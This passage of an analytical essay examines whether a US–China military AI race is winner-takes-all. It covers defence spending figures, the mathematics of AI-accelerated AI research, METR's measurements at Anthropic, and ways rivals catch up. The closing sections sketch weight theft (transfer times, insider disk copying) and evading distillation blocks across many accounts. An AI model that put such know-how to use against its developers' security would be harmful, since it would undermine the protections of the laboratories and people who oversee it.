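# Winner-takes-all competition in AI and whether a military AI race can be controlled

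## The argument and the terms it uses

Winner-takes-all competition in artificial intelligence (AI) is a contest in which whoever first reaches some key level of ability gains nearly all the benefit, and rivals cannot recover. Politicians and strategists in the United States, China and Russia have described the rivalry over AI in roughly these terms since about 2017. Many of them also warn that a military AI race would escape control once it began, because no government could accept coming second. The main case is the competition between the United States and China, which have the world's two largest military budgets and its most capable AI models.

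The warning rests on four claims.

1. A breakthrough in AI gives the state that makes it a large lead.
2. Fast iteration widens that lead. The leader uses its better systems to build the next ones, and gets through more cycles of fielding, observing and improving than a follower can.
3. The lead becomes decisive military power.
4. Fear of losing makes the race ungovernable, because no state will slow down or accept limits while a rival might win.

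Any of these claims can be false while the others are true. A laboratory might make a breakthrough that rivals copy within months. Quick iteration might speed up both sides alike and leave the lag, the time by which the follower trails the leader, unchanged. A country might stay well ahead in AI for a decade and gain little from it in war, because its armed forces adopted the technology slowly or its opponent had nuclear weapons. The claim about fear requires only that governments believe the other three, so two governments that expect a winner-takes-all outcome can run a dangerous race even if they are wrong.

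In *人工智能与未来十年的国际关系* ("Artificial Intelligence and International Relations in the Next Decade"), Huang Zhong (2019) expected AI to set off a new arms race but not, for the time being, to fundamentally change the world's military balance.

### Where the argument came from

On 1 September 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that "whoever becomes leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". He did not explain how leading in AI would lead to ruling the world. Cai Cuihong, in *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* (2019), quotes the remark and then notes that Russia's AI industry lagged behind those of China and the United States. Cai reports that by December Putin was hinting that AI might let Russia rebalance American power. That hope of catching up is hard to reconcile with the idea that the leader takes everything.

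An older and more exact version of the argument appears in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Bostrom was writing about machines far more intelligent than people, and whether a lead in building them would be decisive depended heavily on its length relative to the pace of progress. If AI went from roughly human ability to something far beyond it in days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish before the next one had properly started, but if this took decades, several projects would probably make the transition at the same time.

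Chinese writers reached a similar position through different reasoning. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Military Implications* (2019) reports that Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, believes a state's superiority in AI will quickly become an overwhelming advantage on the battlefield. This resembles Bostrom's view, except that Fu wants discussion confined to AI technologies that already exist, which rules out superintelligence. She also stresses how uncertain the extent and form of AI's military effects remain, and warns that states that respond without understanding the whole could build a new Maginot line, expensive and useless. Feng Shuai and Zhou Yiqi, writing in the Shanghai journal *Global Review* in 2018, described strategic rivalry as moving towards a competition between data and algorithms, and emphasised first-mover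 advantage. Cai takes a specific military mechanism from a separate article by Feng, in which the side with better AI could judge how likely and how destructive an opponent's nuclear retaliation would be. That would widen its own options and make the other side's threats less credible.

Cai's own essay, published in a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), is the most useful of these early texts because she considers both the good and bad effects of AI. Her subject is strategic stability, which, in the sense derived from a 1990 Soviet-American statement, means that neither side has a motive to launch a nuclear first strike. It has two parts: crisis stability, when no state gains by striking first in a crisis, and arms-race stability, when no state gains by building up its forces. Among the economic effects of AI, Cai lists "winner-takes-all" as bad for stability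 and a shorter catch-up cycle as good for it. If one country collects the gains of the new industrial revolution, the balance among the great powers suffers, and Cai thinks this prospect is an important reason why countries are hurrying. But she also sees the gap between leaders and followers shrinking. When Britain launched the First Opium War in 1839, China was still an agricultural society, decades if not centuries behind Britain in technology. Cai writes that with smartphones, driverless cars and cashless payment, developing countries have had the chance to make similar progress within a year or two.

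Those examples are consumer technologies, which companies sell openly and competitors can take apart. A government would guard a military breakthrough more closely, so a catch-up time of a year or two may be optimistic for weapons. Still, Cai frames the problem better than the slogan does. AI can concentrate power, but it can also spread quickly, and we can tell which effect is larger at a given time only by measuring. She also recognizes fear as a separate influence, arguing that states that put their trust in technology and power often act out of extreme panic about an adversary overtaking them and pay too little attention to whether their tools work.

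### First-mover advantage, general AI and loss of control

First-mover advantage means any benefit of being first, including one that soon fades. Winner-takes-all is the extreme case, in which the first mover gains nearly everything and rivals cannot win it back. Writers often treat the two as the same, and the history of industrialisation shows why this is tempting. Paul Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) reports that in 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled over 80 percent of the world's land surface.

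The winner in that case was a continent rather than a single country. Britain industrialised first, but Germany also more than doubled its output per head between 1830 and 1890, while Russia's grew by only 7 percent. The gap also took a century to open. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, expects early adopters of AI to gain in much the same way, mostly through civilian productivity gains that compound over the years. On this view, adopting AI early matters a great deal, but a six-month lead may hardly matter.

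A second confusion is about what kind of AI the race involves. Narrow AI does a specific task, such as recognising speech or guiding a drone to a target. General AI would reason, plan and learn across the range of things that people can do. The China Arms Control and Disarmament Association also requires general AI to have an autonomous consciousness, but most AI researchers leave that out because a machine could do the work without it. The association's most striking military example is a narrow AI program called Alpha. In a simulated air battle in 2016, Alpha flew an F-15 fighter and defeated a human-piloted F-22, a newer and better aircraft, because it could react 250 times faster. A lead in such software helps in air combat but not in a different task, such as finding submarines.

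Bostrom's decisive advantage requires a broader system, one that can do research and so improve weapons, industry and itself together. Much of the public argument bases the size of the prize on general AI but takes its evidence from drones. The gap between general and military AI has narrowed since 2019, as armed forces have begun to use frontier models, the most capable general models of their time, for particular military jobs. But a state can still lead in one while trailing in the other, and evidence about drone software does not settle what a lead in general AI would be worth.

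The word "uncontrollable" also has two meanings. In one sense, it describes a race that states cannot stop because of the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in 1978. Steps that one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, the other responds, and both may end up worse off. Scharre thinks the security dilemma describes military AI much better than the term "arms race" does. He also cites the political scientist Charles Glaser's point that competing can be rational even when a rival will arm in response, so a security dilemma does not prove that restraint would leave a state better off.

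The word's other sense describes weapons that people cannot direct. An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action. Warships have carried air-defence systems with an automatic mode since the 1980s, because incoming missiles can leave a crew too little time to respond. Scharre worries that machine control will spread from this narrow use to a whole front. Some Chinese scholars have written of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for humans to make the decisions, and American writers have written of "hyperwar". In an October 2025 podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre compared the danger to stock trading, where algorithms act in milliseconds and have caused sudden crashes. Exchanges can halt trading when prices swing too far, but nobody has the authority to halt the fighting in a war.

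Control of the race and control of the weapons can fail separately. Two states could race without restraint while their officers kept firm command of every weapon, and a state with no rival could field a system that nobody could stop. The remedies also differ, with agreements between governments for the race and testing, design and command procedures for the weapons. Speed links the two problems. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defense, asked in 2016 how America would respond if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even bad ones. If America responds by automating too, an uncontrolled race will produce weapons that people cannot direct. Scharre expects a shift on that scale to take decades.

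### The spending test for an arms race

"Arms race" has a narrower meaning in the study of war than in headlines. Scharre takes his definition from a 1979 article by the political scientist Michael Wallace, in which an arms race involves simultaneous, abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more states. The states must have roughly comparable capabilities and closely interdependent foreign and defence policies, and the growth must come from their military competition rather than domestic causes. Wallace put the historical average for spending growth at 4 to 5 percent a year, after inflation. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 or 25.

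Scharre concluded in 2021 that "there is no AI arms race." The United States and China arguably met the conditions about rivalry and comparable strength, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had identified $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, about 0.7 percent of more than $700 billion. The comparison is indirect because Wallace's test concerns the growth rate of spending rather than AI's share of it, but an item that small could not have driven abnormal growth in the whole budget. In the Rodriguez interview, Scharre held to his conclusion, putting AI at about 1 percent of the Pentagon's budget and calling it "not even a priority". He described the rivalry as a contest of adoption, in which a lead of six to twelve months over Chinese laboratories is of no use to a military that is five or ten years behind the technology.

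Six months later, the Pentagon published a budget request that changes the calculation. The totals below come from the *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026), published by the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself. The percentages are calculated from those totals and are not adjusted for inflation.

| US fiscal year | Defence total ($ billion) | Change on previous year |
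|---|---|---|
| 2025, actual | 861.9 | |
| 2026, enacted | 1,009.1 | +17% |
| 2027, requested | 1,450.0 | +44% |
| 2027, without the separate $350 billion | 1,100.0 | +9% |

With inflation of around 3 percent, the growth in 2026 and the full request for 2027 would both still be well above Wallace's threshold. But $350 billion of the request depends on a later reconciliation bill. Without it, the 2027 figure drops below 10 percent, so American spending would count as abnormal for a second year running only if Congress passes the bill.

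The dependence is even greater for AI. The Department of War asked for $58.5 billion for AI and for the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services. That is 4 percent of the total request, several times the share that Scharre used, although the comparison is rough because these categories are wider than Bloomberg's. Of the $58.5 billion, $46 billion is for computing infrastructure that the government would own, a programme that had no funding in 2025 or 2026, according to the military news site Defence Blog. All of the $46 billion is in the reconciliation request, and the department describes it as a multi-year investment, so comparing it with a single year's budget overstates its share. Without it, about $12.5 billion remains, which is again close to 1 percent.

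The most dramatic increase is for drones. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that funding for one office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion in one year. Only $1 billion of that is in the base budget, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail 55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026), and much of the increase comes from routing a new programme through a small office. A fairer measure is spending on drones and on defences against them, which ExecutiveGov reports would triple to more than $74 billion.

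Little of the drone plan's spending is on AI in a strict sense. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides the plan's $53.6 billion core into $16.9 billion for buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion for counter-drone defences, $13.5 billion for logistics, $4.3 billion for personnel and training, and $4.5 billion for the software and control systems that let machines operate together. The budget does show that officials take fast iteration seriously. One official told DefenseScoop (2026) that the money is for research and development rather than one large purchase, because drone innovation now happens "in terms of weeks". The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy also emphasises speed.

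Wallace's remaining conditions are harder to meet. They require the growth to come from rivalry, but the Department of War wants the $350 billion for many things, including $113 billion for the defence industrial base, $36 billion mainly for barracks and other facilities, and school vouchers for service members' children. Without the $102.5 billion for AI and autonomy, the department's total request would still be a third higher than the 2026 budget. AI is a large new item in the build-up, which also has other causes.

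An arms race also requires at least two countries. The Chinese government announced defence budget increases of 7.2 percent in each of 2023, 2024 and 2025, which is above Wallace's normal range but below his threshold. Outside analysts generally believe that China spends more than it declares, and Beijing publishes no figure for military AI, so nobody can apply the test to China with any confidence. Scharre's verdict was right for 2021. If Congress funds the 2027 request, that spending will undercut his main premise, that the sums are far too small to matter. It would still be evidence of abnormal growth in only one country, and AI would account for only part of that growth.

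## How a small lead in AI research can grow

A laboratory that builds a better AI model can use it to help build the next one. This feedback is the main reason to think that a lead of a few months could grow until no rival can catch up. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that, because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work would design even better machines, leading to an "intelligence explosion". Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, works through the mathematics and warns that the feedback would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reject racing but list the expected explosion among the common arguments for it. According to that argument, once AI can greatly speed up AI research, general AI and a decisive strategic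 advantage both look close.

### The research loop

The feedback loop proceeds in small steps. Researchers give a new model work they used to do themselves, such as writing the code for an experiment, finding out why it crashed and comparing the results, so they get through more experiments in a month. Some of those experiments reveal a cheaper way to train or better training data, which makes the next model more capable. The researchers then hand over more of their work to that model, including some decisions about which experiments to run.

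*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop in AI research into three links: a more capable model supplies more research labour, more labour raises the total research effort, and more effort produces a more capable model. A weakness in any link weakens the whole loop. For example, even with almost free labour, progress would be slow if every experiment had to wait for chips.

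Until recently, it was unclear whether better models even increased the amount of work people could do. In an experiment in early 2025, the evaluation group METR (2026) found that AI tools made experienced open-source programmers take 19 percent longer to finish tasks. When some of the same programmers took part in a later study, AI cut their time by an estimated 18 percent, with an uncertainty range from a 38 percent reduction to a 9 percent increase. METR suspects that the true gain was larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most tended to drop out of the experiment. In a METR (2026) survey published in May, respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later. People are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up, so the direction of that change is more credible than its size.

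Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. But if researchers spend half their time on work other than coding, and no tool can speed up or replace that work, even instant coding can only double their output. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, nevertheless argues from the eightfold increase that coding agents have more than doubled what an Anthropic researcher gets done, provided the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some METR colleagues disagree. A reader of Kwa's note also pointed out that faster coding may let a team test many more ideas while finding good ones about as often as before.

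A lead can also grow through revenue and investment, though more slowly than through changes to a training program, because factories and data centres take time to build. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for chips to run more experiments and train larger models. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. But an early lead in revenue has not guaranteed faster growth. OpenAI started with far more revenue than Anthropic but has grown three- to fourfold a year, while Anthropic has grown tenfold. Investors also provide money before any revenue arrives. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, note that progress in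 AI attracts investment in chips, and that AI may also help to design and make them.

A laboratory with many users can also see where its models fail and which answers people reject. This is probably the weakest feedback loop for research because, as Ord points out, much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which requires no users.

### What a fixed lag is worth

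Suppose a follower repeats the leader's path exactly, τ months later, and that capability doubles every D months. The leader fits τ/D doublings into the lag, so its advantage at any moment is

leader's capability ÷ follower's capability = 2^(τ/D)

If AI capability doubles every 12 months and the follower is six months behind, the leader is half a doubling ahead, or about 1.4 times as capable. If the doubling time falls to 3 months and the follower is still six months behind, the leader is two doublings ahead, or 4 times as capable.

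The ratio would change gradually. Three months after the leader moves to the faster pace, its last six months consist of three slow months and three fast ones. That makes one and a quarter doublings, or a ratio of about 2.4. The ratio reaches 4 after six months, when the follower makes the same jump in pace, and then stays there. Ord gives a more extreme case, in which AI makes research ten times faster, so that each year brings a decade of progress. A rival six months behind would then trail by what used to be five years of work.

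The research loop alone does not lengthen a follower's lag behind the leader. If a laboratory's pace depends only on how good its models already are, a follower that reaches the leader's old level will advance from there at the leader's old pace. The lag grows when the leader has another advantage, such as more chips, and shrinks when the follower can copy the leader. Suppose two laboratories start level, but one has more chips and doubles its capability every six months, while the other takes twelve. After two years, the leader has reached 16 times the starting level and the follower 4 times, which the leader reached a year earlier. This twelve-month lag will keep growing for as long as the difference in chips lasts. The slow feedback through money and computing power may therefore matter more than the research loop for a rival's chances of catching up.

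"Four times as capable" also depends on what is measured. Ord gives the example of chess programs, which have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale that ranks players. Because that scale is logarithmic, the same programs have improved exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent. The same lead can therefore be a large ratio on one scale and a modest difference on another. Neither scale measures military power, because armed forces still have to adopt what laboratories invent.

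### When the ratio itself grows

So far the doubling time has been something given from outside. A standard growth law lets it depend on capability:

dA/dt = kA^φ

Here A is capability and t is time, so dA/dt is the speed of progress. The constant k sets the general pace, and φ (Ord's r) measures how strongly existing capability speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, kA^(φ−1), which determines the doubling time.

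When φ is below 1, the growth rate falls as capability rises. Each doubling takes longer than the last, so a fixed lag contains fewer doublings and the ratio of the leader's capability to the rival's shrinks towards 1. When φ is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio stays constant. When φ is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the ratio grows even though the lag is the same. The table shows a leader that starts out twice as capable as a rival six months behind.

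| φ | Ratio at the start | 3 months later | 5 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 7.0 |

With φ = 2, capability is inversely proportional to the time left before the curve becomes vertical. In the last column, the leader has one month left and the follower has seven, so the ratio of their capabilities is 7.

The value of φ has an economic meaning. Ord starts from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones, in which the speed of progress is δL^λA^(1−β). L is the amount of research labour and δ its productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Now let AI do all the research, and let A stand for how efficiently it turns computing power, C, into labour. Labour is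 then C times A, and substituting this for L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

φ equals 1 + λ − β. It exceeds 1 when λ is larger than β, meaning that extra researchers help more than the shortage of easy ideas hurts. Computing power affects the constant k rather than φ, so more chips make a laboratory faster but do not turn a fading loop into an explosive one.

Under this law, capability becomes infinite within a finite time for any φ above 1. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen, and he thinks the mathematics makes it look too easy because it assumes that every improvement feeds back at once. In practice, each trip around the loop takes time, which he calls the generation time. It is similar to the iteration cycle of a weapon. The generation time may be seconds when a model rewrites the software around itself, months for a better method of basic training, and decades for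 a new kind of chip-making machine. Ord proves that capability can become infinite within a finite time only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. Otherwise, however large the gain from each trip, growth can be faster than exponential, but capability remains finite at any given time.

In a toy model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, AI researchers run on computers and work on making computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The next takes one, because the researchers now think twice as fast, then six months, then three, and after four years the model's speed becomes infinite. Towards the end, the leader's advantage over a follower six months behind keeps doubling. If no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips, growth becomes exponential and the leader's speed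 settles at 4 times the follower's, as in the earlier example. Ord suggests that governments could require frontier laboratories to report their generation times, because governments would need this information to tell how far such a process could go.

### METR's measurements at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on whether AI research is speeding up. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines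 many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the old rate, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

If each doubling of capability takes the same number of points on the index, and the old doubling time was 12 months, then progress at 1.9 times the old pace cuts the doubling time to 6.3 months. By the formula, a six-month lead then makes the leader about 1.9 times as capable as its follower, up from 1.4 at the old pace. This is a real increase, but the ratio is still far below 4.

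Some of the acceleration may come from how it is measured. Bot Mutiny reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different analysis choices, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this drop may occur because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are. However, Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the results from public models alone could be explained by one jump in otherwise unchanged progress, but that newer internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A rival who sees only what a company releases may therefore misjudge both the company's pace and how far behind the rival is.

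The cause of the acceleration matters more than its exact rate, because acceleration is evidence for the loop only if AI itself causes it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but calls this guess very uncertain and believes other factors played a larger part in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration to April 2024, around the time laboratories turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Such a new method can raise the pace once without starting a loop. METR's baseline begins at almost the same date, so the newer acceleration is in addition to the earlier one.

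Growth in computing power is another possible cause of the acceleration. If chips keep multiplying at a steady rate, capability can grow exponentially even with φ below 1, and a faster supply of chips would look like a stronger loop. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain what it saw. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders cannot check this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

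Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress", which the company meets if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with automation as a plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public findings that the company had already met this threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

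The pace of research could double as models improve because φ is above 1, or because AI has taken over a batch of easy research tasks and the remaining ones are about to prove harder. Ord shows that no measurement over a limited period can distinguish an explosive process from one that will fade, because the answer depends on the whole curve. A result above 1 today should therefore raise our estimate of the chance of an explosion, but only by a limited amount.

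### Whether AI can choose the right experiments

If AI could only write code, the pace of research would soon be limited by the humans deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) therefore tests how well AI models design experiments and draw conclusions from them, an ability researchers call taste. It contains eight AI research problems, including some on choosing training data and adapting existing models. The model being tested describes an experiment in words, and a separate coding agent, the same one in every trial, writes the code and runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The model then reads the results and decides what to try next. An attempt ends after 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours of elapsed time.

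Jaffe and Sherburn hired 24 experts to work under the same conditions as the models, at least two on each problem, and used the best human attempt on each as the standard. Their main measure is the ratio of the chip time the expert used to the chip time the model needs to reach the same score. If the expert uses 40 hours and the model 20, the ratio is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, scored 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt by the model cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' efficiency doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled every 3 months since, though the 3-month figure is based on few models and could be anywhere between 1.7 and 5 months.

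With the three-month doubling time from the worked example, a laboratory six months behind would have AI researchers only a quarter as efficient as the leader's. But Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how good the final solutions were, regardless of the time taken. On that scale, the same models doubled their performance every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration, so a six-month lead gives a ratio of only 1.3. Scores tend to rise slowly late in an attempt, so a slightly better model may reach the expert's score many hours sooner. That is an advantage in a race to reach a given level first, but it matters much less if what counts is how good the best system is.

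The tests also favour the models in some respects. The problems fit on one chip and have clear scores, whereas frontier research uses very large clusters and often lacks a good measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by roughly half. In the transcripts they reviewed, the models were worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation, and Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

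None of the 540 solutions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component that was new to the research literature. The human experts' solutions did not contain one either, so this is little evidence of whether the experts are more inventive. It does suggest that the rapid gains so far have come from combining and adapting known methods, and they may slow when those methods run out. The tests also do not measure the choice of which problem to work on, which is part of taste.

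### From a faster pace to a forecast

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's findings to forecast dates for AI progress. They belong to the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*. They calculate that if AI causes 80 percent of a twofold acceleration, it is now speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of about 1.7, five months ahead of their scenario. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast of the group, and he gave only even odds of reaching that point before 2029.

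This forecast takes METR's numbers as its main input, so it is not independent evidence and shares their uncertainty, including the guess about the 80 percent. The forecasters published within a week and warned of possible errors in the modelling, though they thought it very unlikely that any would undermine the main conclusions. In a similar exercise a month earlier, Jaffe and Sherburn put their own doubling time into the AI Futures Project's model, and the probability that improving taste alone would produce an explosion rose from 51 to 88 percent. They call this a naive extrapolation rather than a forecast, because it assumes that a trend from eight small problems holds across all of AI research.

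### What could slow the loop down

The philosopher David Thorstad makes the general case for doubt in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues suggest may be among the strongest arguments on that side. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance. In Jones's model, β represents the growing difficulty of finding ideas. If β is larger than λ, φ is below 1 and the follower gains on the leader in relative terms. Thorstad's argument about performance is weaker because, as the chess example showed, the same improvement can look modest on one scale and exponential on another.

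In *The economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), which Jaffe and Sherburn summarise, Tom Cunningham and colleagues model progress in AI methods as sustaining itself only if each extra point on the Epoch index raises research effort by about 17 percent. From the productivity gains companies have reported, they estimate a rise of about 9 percent. On those figures, AI progress speeds up further research, but not enough to sustain itself.

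Jaffe and Sherburn reply that the estimate leaves out taste, the ability to choose better experiments. They estimate that better choices make each hour of chip time about 16 percent more useful per index point. With taste included, the loop sustains itself over most of the range that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible for the returns to better researchers. But Jaffe and Sherburn assume that AI directs every experiment and that no research money goes to people. If a third of the spending still goes to human researchers, the loop sustains itself only in the upper half of that range, and not at all once experiments take more than about 30 percent of spending. The explosive case therefore depends on nearly full automation, which no laboratory has reached.

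The shortage of chips for experiments is harder to judge. Davidson thinks METR's result rules out the view of some economists that it would cancel most of the benefit of extra labour almost immediately, because Anthropic appears to have roughly doubled its pace through more labour. A limit could still appear later, which he always considered more plausible. Many important methods may also work only in very large models. Small, quick experiments would then miss them, and even a laboratory with brilliant AI researchers would have to wait for the next giant training run. Davidson has become much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an explosion would follow.

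I find Davidson's distinction persuasive.

 It separates two things that forecasts often run together: how soon machines take over the research, and how much faster the research then goes.

Ord expects an explosion, if one happens, to go through several phases. Growth starts at the pace of human research and accelerates as AI shortens the time between AI generations. Once that time cannot get any shorter, growth settles into a fast exponential. It then levels off as capability approaches a ceiling, which might come from the algorithms, the chips or the available data. The leader's advantage over a follower that stayed a fixed time behind would widen during the acceleration, hold steady during the fast exponential and shrink near the ceiling. A rival six months behind would reach the same ceiling six months later, unless the leader had used the time to stop it.

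## How rivals close the gap

A leader keeps its lead only if the follower has to repeat the leader's work at the same cost. Usually the follower can skip some of it. It can read what the leader publishes, hire the people who did the work, copy a finished model with or without permission, or make the same discovery on its own a little later. Copying gives the follower a working model but teaches it little about building the next one. The other routes provide knowledge, but the follower still has to pay for training.

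### Papers and people

When a lab publishes its research, rivals get the ideas the same day. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, in June 2017. OpenAI released its first GPT model, built on that design, a year later, and by the end of 2022 Google was trying to catch up with OpenAI. But rivals who read a paper still need chips, data and engineers, and they have to use trial and error to find the many settings it leaves out.

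Laboratories can block this route by not publishing, and the leading American ones now keep most of their training methods secret. Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment are a recent example. But ideas also flow from China to the United States. Caixin Global (2026), summarising Stanford's AI Index, reports that China leads in publications, with 41 percent of the top papers. If both countries stopped publishing, American laboratories would also lose a large source of ideas.

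Researchers who join a rival bring knowledge that published papers leave out, including which experiments failed. A researcher who knows that seven of ten promising ideas do not work can save a new employer months of computing time. California's courts do not enforce agreements that forbid employees to join a competitor, so laboratories there can do little to stop researchers from moving to a rival.

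Meta's recovery suggests how quickly a rival can catch up. In the summer of 2025, after a disappointing model, Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals for a new laboratory. In April 2026 it released Muse Spark, which scores 155.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, slightly below what Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had scored two months earlier. Hiring doesn't fully explain the recovery, because Meta also had one of the world's largest computing budgets.

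Senior staff also move between countries. In early 2025 Wu Yonghui left Google to lead basic AI research at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok. Governments could restrict such moves with visa rules or security clearances, but many researchers in American laboratories are foreign citizens, so the leading country would lose some of its own researchers if the rules were strict.

### Copying a finished model

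When a developer publishes a model's weights, the trained parameters that determine its behaviour, anyone with enough chips can run the model that day and adapt it to new uses. They do not get the training data or the full method. The developer can prevent others from using the model this way only by keeping the weights private, because nobody can recall a file once others have downloaded it. The strongest open-weight models are now Chinese, so their publication helps American companies and every other country at least as much as it helps China.

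Distillation works even when the weights are private. The follower sends many questions to the stronger model, called the teacher, and trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the answers. If the teacher shows its reasoning, the student can learn from that too. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, calls distillation a major reason why Chinese models have gained on American ones, and argues that because of it, limits on chip exports are not enough to keep a lead.

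Elbaum's main illustration makes distillation look cheaper than it is. In 2023 Stanford researchers produced a model called Alpaca for about $600, which he compares with the $82,000 cost of training Meta's Llama. But they made Alpaca by training Llama on the outputs of an OpenAI model, so the $600 came on top of the $82,000. This extra training taught Alpaca to follow instructions, but most of what it knew came from Llama's original training. A follower that relies on distillation still needs a good base model, either its own or someone else's with open weights.

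Distillation also cannot begin until the follower can query the model it wants to copy. A laboratory can hide its model's reasoning and block accounts that send suspicious volumes of questions, although a determined follower can spread its questions over thousands of accounts. Elbaum instead proposes that the Pentagon place liaison staff inside frontier companies and, when they see a breakthrough coming, arrange a period of exclusive access before the public release. The military would use that period to adapt the model with fresh data from the field. This would delay copying but not stop it, and the company would lose revenue while it waited.

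Stealing the leader's model weights transfers the most capability in a single step, because the thief gets the model's full capability without waiting for a release. The files are large but manageable. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A closed model of that size would take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter, and a connection of one gigabit per second could transfer it in a little over six hours. If the laboratory limited outgoing traffic to a hundredth of that speed, the theft would take 26 days, giving security staff a chance to notice. An insider could avoid the network by copying the weights to a disk. In a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organisation, Sella Nevo and colleagues listed 38 distinct ways to attack model weights.

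Constantin (2026), in *Labs told NSA they could plausibly break encryption with more compute*, cites a December *Financial Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI remain vulnerable to state hackers. A thief who stole a model would still need chips to run it for many users, and would not automatically learn how to train its successor. But a stolen model that can do AI research could help with that training, so theft would matter more if the feedback loop from AI doing AI research became strong.

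### Chips and independent discovery

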